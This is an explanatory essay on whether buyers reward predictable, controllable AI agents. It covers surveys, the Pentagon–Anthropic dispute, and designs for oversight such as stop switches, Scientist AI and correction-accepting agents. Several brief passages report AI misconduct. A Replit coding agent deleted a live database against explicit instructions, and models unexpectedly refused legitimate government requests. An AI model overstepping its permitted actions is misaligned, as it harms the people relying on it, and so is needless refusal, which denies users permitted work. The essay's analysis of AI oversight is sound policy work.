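| Reliability in everyday use | 15% |
| Control over what the agent does | 15% |
| Close fit with a leading model | About 10% |
| Ease of development | 8% |
| Total cost | 4% |

Reliability and control together slightly exceed flexibility, but neither ranks first on its own. Flexibility here partly means the freedom to change suppliers, which gives buyers control but does not make an agent more predictable. The low figure for cost is doubtful, because the same respondents rated their software lowest on value for money.

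In the same survey, 31% of respondents put monitoring and debugging first in their spending, and 30% put enforcing security and permissions first. Yet 21% controlled what an agent spent only by reading records afterwards, and had no way to stop it while it was running. Only 16% said that more than half of their AI systems were complex enough to count as true multi-step agents, which means many of the opinions about agents came from organisations that still mainly used simpler assistants.

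### The strongest model, with restrictions around it

Teams usually want the most capable model. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models from leading companies. Engineers typically tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best. They considered the running costs small compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the agent saved. Only six of the 20 teams had given a model any further training.

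Teams with this preference may still have cared about reliability. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on a single try and completed nearly half of the tasks on every try. A buyer may therefore choose the strongest model partly because it fails less often. But Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. A buyer who valued consistency above everything else might have chosen a small model, and few of the interviewed teams seem to have done so.

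Most buyers did not go back to ordinary software, which is usually more predictable. Among survey respondents who had compared an agent with other ways of doing the same job, 83% preferred the agent. The respondents had built the agents, so they were hardly neutral. The most common reason for using an agent was higher productivity, which 80% mentioned, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk.

Buyers' demand for predictability has therefore shaped mainly the software around the models. Agent Script restricted what the language model was allowed to decide without changing the model itself. The step limits, read-only access and human approvals in Pan and colleagues' study also restrict the model from outside, like the limits that switches enforce on an airliner's network. A business can add such restrictions without the model supplier's help.

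In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their own success more accurately, changes that cautious buyers would welcome. The researchers suspect that AI companies trained for this deliberately, but the training methods are secret, and demand from business customers is only one possible reason for such training. Consistency, which matters most to a company that repeats the same task thousands of times, improved little.

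Model suppliers also have customers who want variety rather than predictability. Someone using a model to think of product names would be annoyed to get the same list every time. A supplier that sells one model to both kinds of customer has good reason to let those who want restrictions add them.

These purchases cannot show whether businesses would pay for a model with a more predictable architecture, because the teams compared only models that were hard to predict. They apparently had no equally capable alternative.

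## Whether buyer demand would favour more controllable AI

Businesses have so far made AI agents predictable mainly by restricting them from outside. Whether they would also pay for AI built to be easier to control depends partly on who controls it, because buyer control serves the customer but human oversight can overrule them.

The same feature can improve both buyer control and human oversight. Suppose a shop's AI agent starts paying every refund twice. A switch that immediately stops the agent would save the shop money and let people correct the system. Some companies in VentureBeat's surveys had no way to stop a running agent's spending, so a supplier who sold them such a switch would improve both control and oversight.

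The two conflict when a customer wants to be free to use a system in ways that someone else has reason to prevent. This happened in 2026 between the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not see these limits as a security risk while they were in force, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that period, according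 to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label lets the government exclude a company that might expose it to spying or sabotage.

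Both sides appealed to predictability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the limits reflected what his company knew about how its models fail. The department worried that Claude might unexpectedly block some applications, an objection that Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) attributes to an official. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This argument applies whether or not the department wanted to do what Anthropic prohibited. A Pentagon spokesman denied in February that it did, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station.

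The two prohibitions could not have stopped an operation by themselves, because they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude did unexpectedly refuse some requests from another part of the government, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The department used a separate version built for national security work.

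The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she accepted that the department could choose any supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorised. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the judges were also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

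Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once it was running on government systems. But the appeals court had noted in April that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and an update can change how a model behaves. The department could test each update before installing it, as Minuteman's contractors checked every change a component maker reported, although language models are far harder to test than diodes.

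On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not done so when he wrote on 20 November. The department has meanwhile moved to other suppliers. By early October it had stopped using Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that some of the new models are tuned for military use.

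The department gave up a model it valued to get this control. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and Scientific American points out that experienced operators had learned which of its answers needed a second look. They now have to learn how different models fail, so the department has temporarily lost some predictability in exchange for control. The loss was limited, since Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. Lin's ruling also suggests that anger at Anthropic played a part in the decision. The case is also an imperfect test of demand for human oversight, because the department objected partly to a private company setting the limits.

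### Candidate designs

Engineers have proposed several ways to make AI easier to control, and they differ in how much a buyer must give up. The easiest to buy is a general model inside a fixed workflow, which most businesses already use. The buyer knows the order of the steps and can replace the model, but the workflow handles unforeseen requests poorly.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and running time. No single agent would pursue goals across all of them. One service might draft a contract, another check its figures and a third suggest improvements to the first. Drexler argued that companies could automate even AI research this way. A buyer could test each service separately, but errors can enter at each handover and compound.

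Suppliers now sell teams of specialised agents that resemble Drexler's services, but many of these agents are the same general model with different instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A buyer can still give each agent separate permissions, but cannot count on one agent to catch another's mistakes.

Models that are interpretable by design, such as the additive credit models described earlier, have an internal structure that people can follow. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea to images in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their program first estimates features that a doctor would recognise in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and then grades the arthritis using only those features. A doctor who sees a wrong feature can correct it and get a new grade. This approach is harder to apply to language because nobody can list in advance all the features that matter.

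In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a small language model's internal connections to zero, then traced the few it used for simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark in a program. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The start-up Guide Labs released a larger interpretable model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026, so interpretable models may not always need so much extra computing.

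Another proposal is to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with three parts. A world model represents mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the actions against both. For a program that charges a large battery, the world model would describe how current produces heat, and the specification might set a limit of 60°C. The proof depends on the world model being accurate. If a proof limits the chance of overheating to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, the buyer can be confident only that the risk is no more than about 1%.

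Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for research on this approach. Since August 2025, Amazon has sold a related but more limited tool called Automated Reasoning checks. It turns a company's written policy into logical rules and tests a language model's answers against them. The tool suits questions such as whether an employee qualifies for leave, but the customer must make sure the rules accurately capture the policy.

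*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more likely theories. The system has no goals of its own, and a buyer who wants work done would still need a person or an agent to do it, but the system could check an agent's proposed actions. Suppose an action's risk of harm is 0.1% under a theory with 90% of the weight and 20% under a theory with the other 10%. The average is about 2.1%, so a company with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the risk is below that limit under the more likely theory. Bengio started a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design.

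The remaining approach keeps the general agent and trains it to accept correction. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, support for appropriate human oversight generally takes priority over Claude's other aims, including helpfulness. Claude may disagree or decline to take part, but should not resist when people with the proper authority stop or retrain it.

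OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The new version includes a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Customers therefore get considerable control, but the supplier keeps the final say, which was what Hegseth objected to in Anthropic's case.

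Customers may find the new Spec less predictable in one respect. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions so they can use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. A model that does this well will produce fewer absurd results, but its customer cannot predict its behaviour from the instructions alone. The practical change may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

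| Design | What the buyer gains | What the buyer gives up | Built or sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model in a fixed workflow | Known steps and a free choice of model | Help with unforeseen requests | Widely sold |
| Collection of narrow services | Separate tests and permissions | Time and accuracy at handovers | Partly, often on one general model |
| Interpretable by design | Reasons that match the calculation | Much more computing, for language | Sold to lenders, experimental for language |
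| Formal guarantees | Proof under stated assumptions | Open-ended tasks | Policy checks sold, full systems in research |
| Scientist AI | Risk estimates from a system that does not act | Work done without a person or agent | In research |
| General agent trained to accept correction | Full range of abilities | Proof that the training worked | Widely sold |

### The case for market pressure

People who expect the market to reward control can point to how language models became a business. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue text but often failed to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the company trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Reviewers preferred the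 answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT.

The researchers argued that developers will more readily adopt a method for making AI follow human intentions if it does little harm to performance. In this case, the method made the product much better. But following instructions gives buyers control, so customers had an obvious reason to pay for it. They had no equally obvious reason to pay for a model that lets other people overrule them.

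Failures also give customers and suppliers a reason to want control. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because its website's chatbot had given wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted an investor's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. As in many of the historical cases, the supplier restricted what the system could reach and kept the same kind of model.

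Insurers could make this pressure more systematic. *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by the founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers have repeatedly helped to create safety standards because they pay for accidents. One of its examples is the American fire insurers who supported the testing of electrical equipment in the 1890s. An insurer can refuse to cover a risky product or charge more for it, so even a buyer who knows little about the technology gets a price that reflects the danger. The founders' company wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for agents that meet it. They profit if their argument is right, but the mechanism is plausible wherever insurers can estimate the risk.

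### Agents, outsiders and hidden properties

The writer Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) challenged the idea that people will be content with controllable tools. In this debate, a tool gives advice and leaves the action to a person, whereas an agent acts. Gwern's economic argument is that the person slows everything down. If a company's AI proposes 10,000 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, the company must employ about 21 full-time reviewers, while a competitor that lets its agent act without review needs none.

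Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to read, which calculations to run and which experiments to try, while a tool is limited to what a person gives it. Even a customer who wants only an answer may therefore get a better one from an agent. Coding agents support this, since they can run a program, read the error message and try again.

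The best reply treats these two advantages separately. An agent can choose its own calculations and experiments in an isolated environment, as one of the teams in the Berkeley survey allowed, and a person can still approve the result before it affects anything else. The company can also review only actions that are costly or hard to undo. If these make up 2% of the 10,000, one person can check them in less than three and a half hours. This keeps much of the agent's advantage, but it works only if the company can identify those actions in advance. As agents become more reliable, the company will also be tempted to review fewer actions.

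Market pressure for safeguards is weaker when outsiders suffer the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. The failure would cost the buyer $1 million and outsiders $20 million. On average, the safeguard saves the buyer only $10,000, so the buyer will leave it out, although it would save the buyer and outsiders a total of $210,000. If the law makes the buyer pay a quarter of the outsiders' losses, the buyer's expected saving rises to $60,000 and the safeguard is worth buying.

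Credit scoring shows that the law can change a buyer's incentives, but damages do not always do so. A company with only $3 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected saving would be at most $30,000. Compulsory insurance can help, because the insurer has the money and a reason to insist on the safeguard. Insurance is less useful for harms to which courts assign no monetary value. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, the people under surveillance may have no claim against the government or its suppliers.

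Buyers also cannot see some of the properties that matter most. A company can count how often an agent gets an invoice wrong, but it will rarely see how the agent responds to correction in an emergency. If an agent passes all n independent runs of a test, a buyer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the test.

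Specialist evaluators can run more tests than a customer can, and share their findings through certificates. Many buyers would do even better with a stop switch outside the model, where an engineer can check that it cuts off the agent's access whatever the agent is doing. But the switch only helps if someone notices that something has gone wrong.

Customer demand has the least influence on how AI companies use their own models. Developers use new models for their own programming and research before selling them, so a customer's refusal to buy comes too late to prevent an accident during that period. Developers do bear some of the losses from such accidents, and customers could ask about internal practices before signing a contract, as Autonetics did when it sent inspectors into its suppliers' factories. But a small customer lacks that power, and the developer might not wait for its approval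 anyway. Regulation can address internal use more directly. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Applying the historical conditions

In the historical cases where predictability prevailed, the buyers usually suffered from failures themselves. AI buyers often do too, and the Air Canada decision confirms that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. The European Union is about to extend manufacturers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will not have to prove negligence, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which gives suppliers a strong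 reason to keep good records. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but it does not compensate businesses. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate AI liability directive that would have made some other claims easier.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. A business that loses this cover bears more of the cost itself, which should make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion. Some insurers, however, sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that in effect insure a system's predictability. They can pay out when the system performs much worse than it did at first, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

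Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a $1 million claim in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If the failures instead come from a faulty update that affects every company, the insurer may pay nothing for centuries and then face $10 billion of claims at once. An insurer worried about this would favour limits that keep working when the model fails, or customers who use different models, but it might also refuse to insure any of these companies.

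Buyers have more influence when they can check a product before purchase, and American rules help civilian agencies do this. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions with serious consequences for people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply. A companion memorandum covers purchases, so suppliers have a reason to produce the evidence agencies need. But officials can waive requirements that would seriously impede an agency's work, and the Orange Book's history shows how much a waiver can weaken a demand. The rules also exempt national security systems.

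Coordination among buyers is limited even within one government. Civilian agencies are supposed to ask for human oversight, while the Defense Department requires contracts that permit any lawful use. The department has more influence than its spending on Claude suggests. Its agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic attributes billions of dollars in lost business to the designation. Anthropic still kept its two prohibitions. The department got what it wanted by changing suppliers, which may matter more than Anthropic's refusal to the next supplier considering similar limits.

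All the successful cases shared two conditions, one of which was that buyers refused the less predictable product. Many businesses meet this condition for workflows and permissions because they refuse to deploy unrestricted agents, but they do not refuse models whose inner workings nobody understands. The Defense Department did refuse a product, at some disadvantage to itself, but it did so because of the supplier's limits. Buyers who want fewer surprises may also reject a supplier's safeguards if those safeguards sometimes block legitimate work.

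The other shared condition was that the more predictable product came close to the alternative in price and performance. Fixed workflows easily meet this condition, since they can cost less to run than an agent that chooses its own steps. Agents trained to accept correction also meet it, because the customer gets the same general model. A language model that needs 100 times as much computing is too expensive for almost every buyer. Formal guarantees could be competitive where a failure is very expensive and engineers already have good mathematical models, as in power grids or aircraft controls. Scientist AI might be affordable as a check on another model if it runs only for the few actions that matter, but nobody can judge its price until a supplier offers it.

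Competition from mass-market general models is the most serious obstacle to a new architecture. Suppliers of general models earn money from every kind of customer and spend it on improving the next version. An interpretable or provable alternative would start with far fewer customers and could fall further behind each year, as token bus did. External checks avoid this problem because they work with the general model and remain useful when it improves. Buyers who want predictability are thus more likely to pay for a Scientist AI that supervises popular agents than for one designed to replace them.
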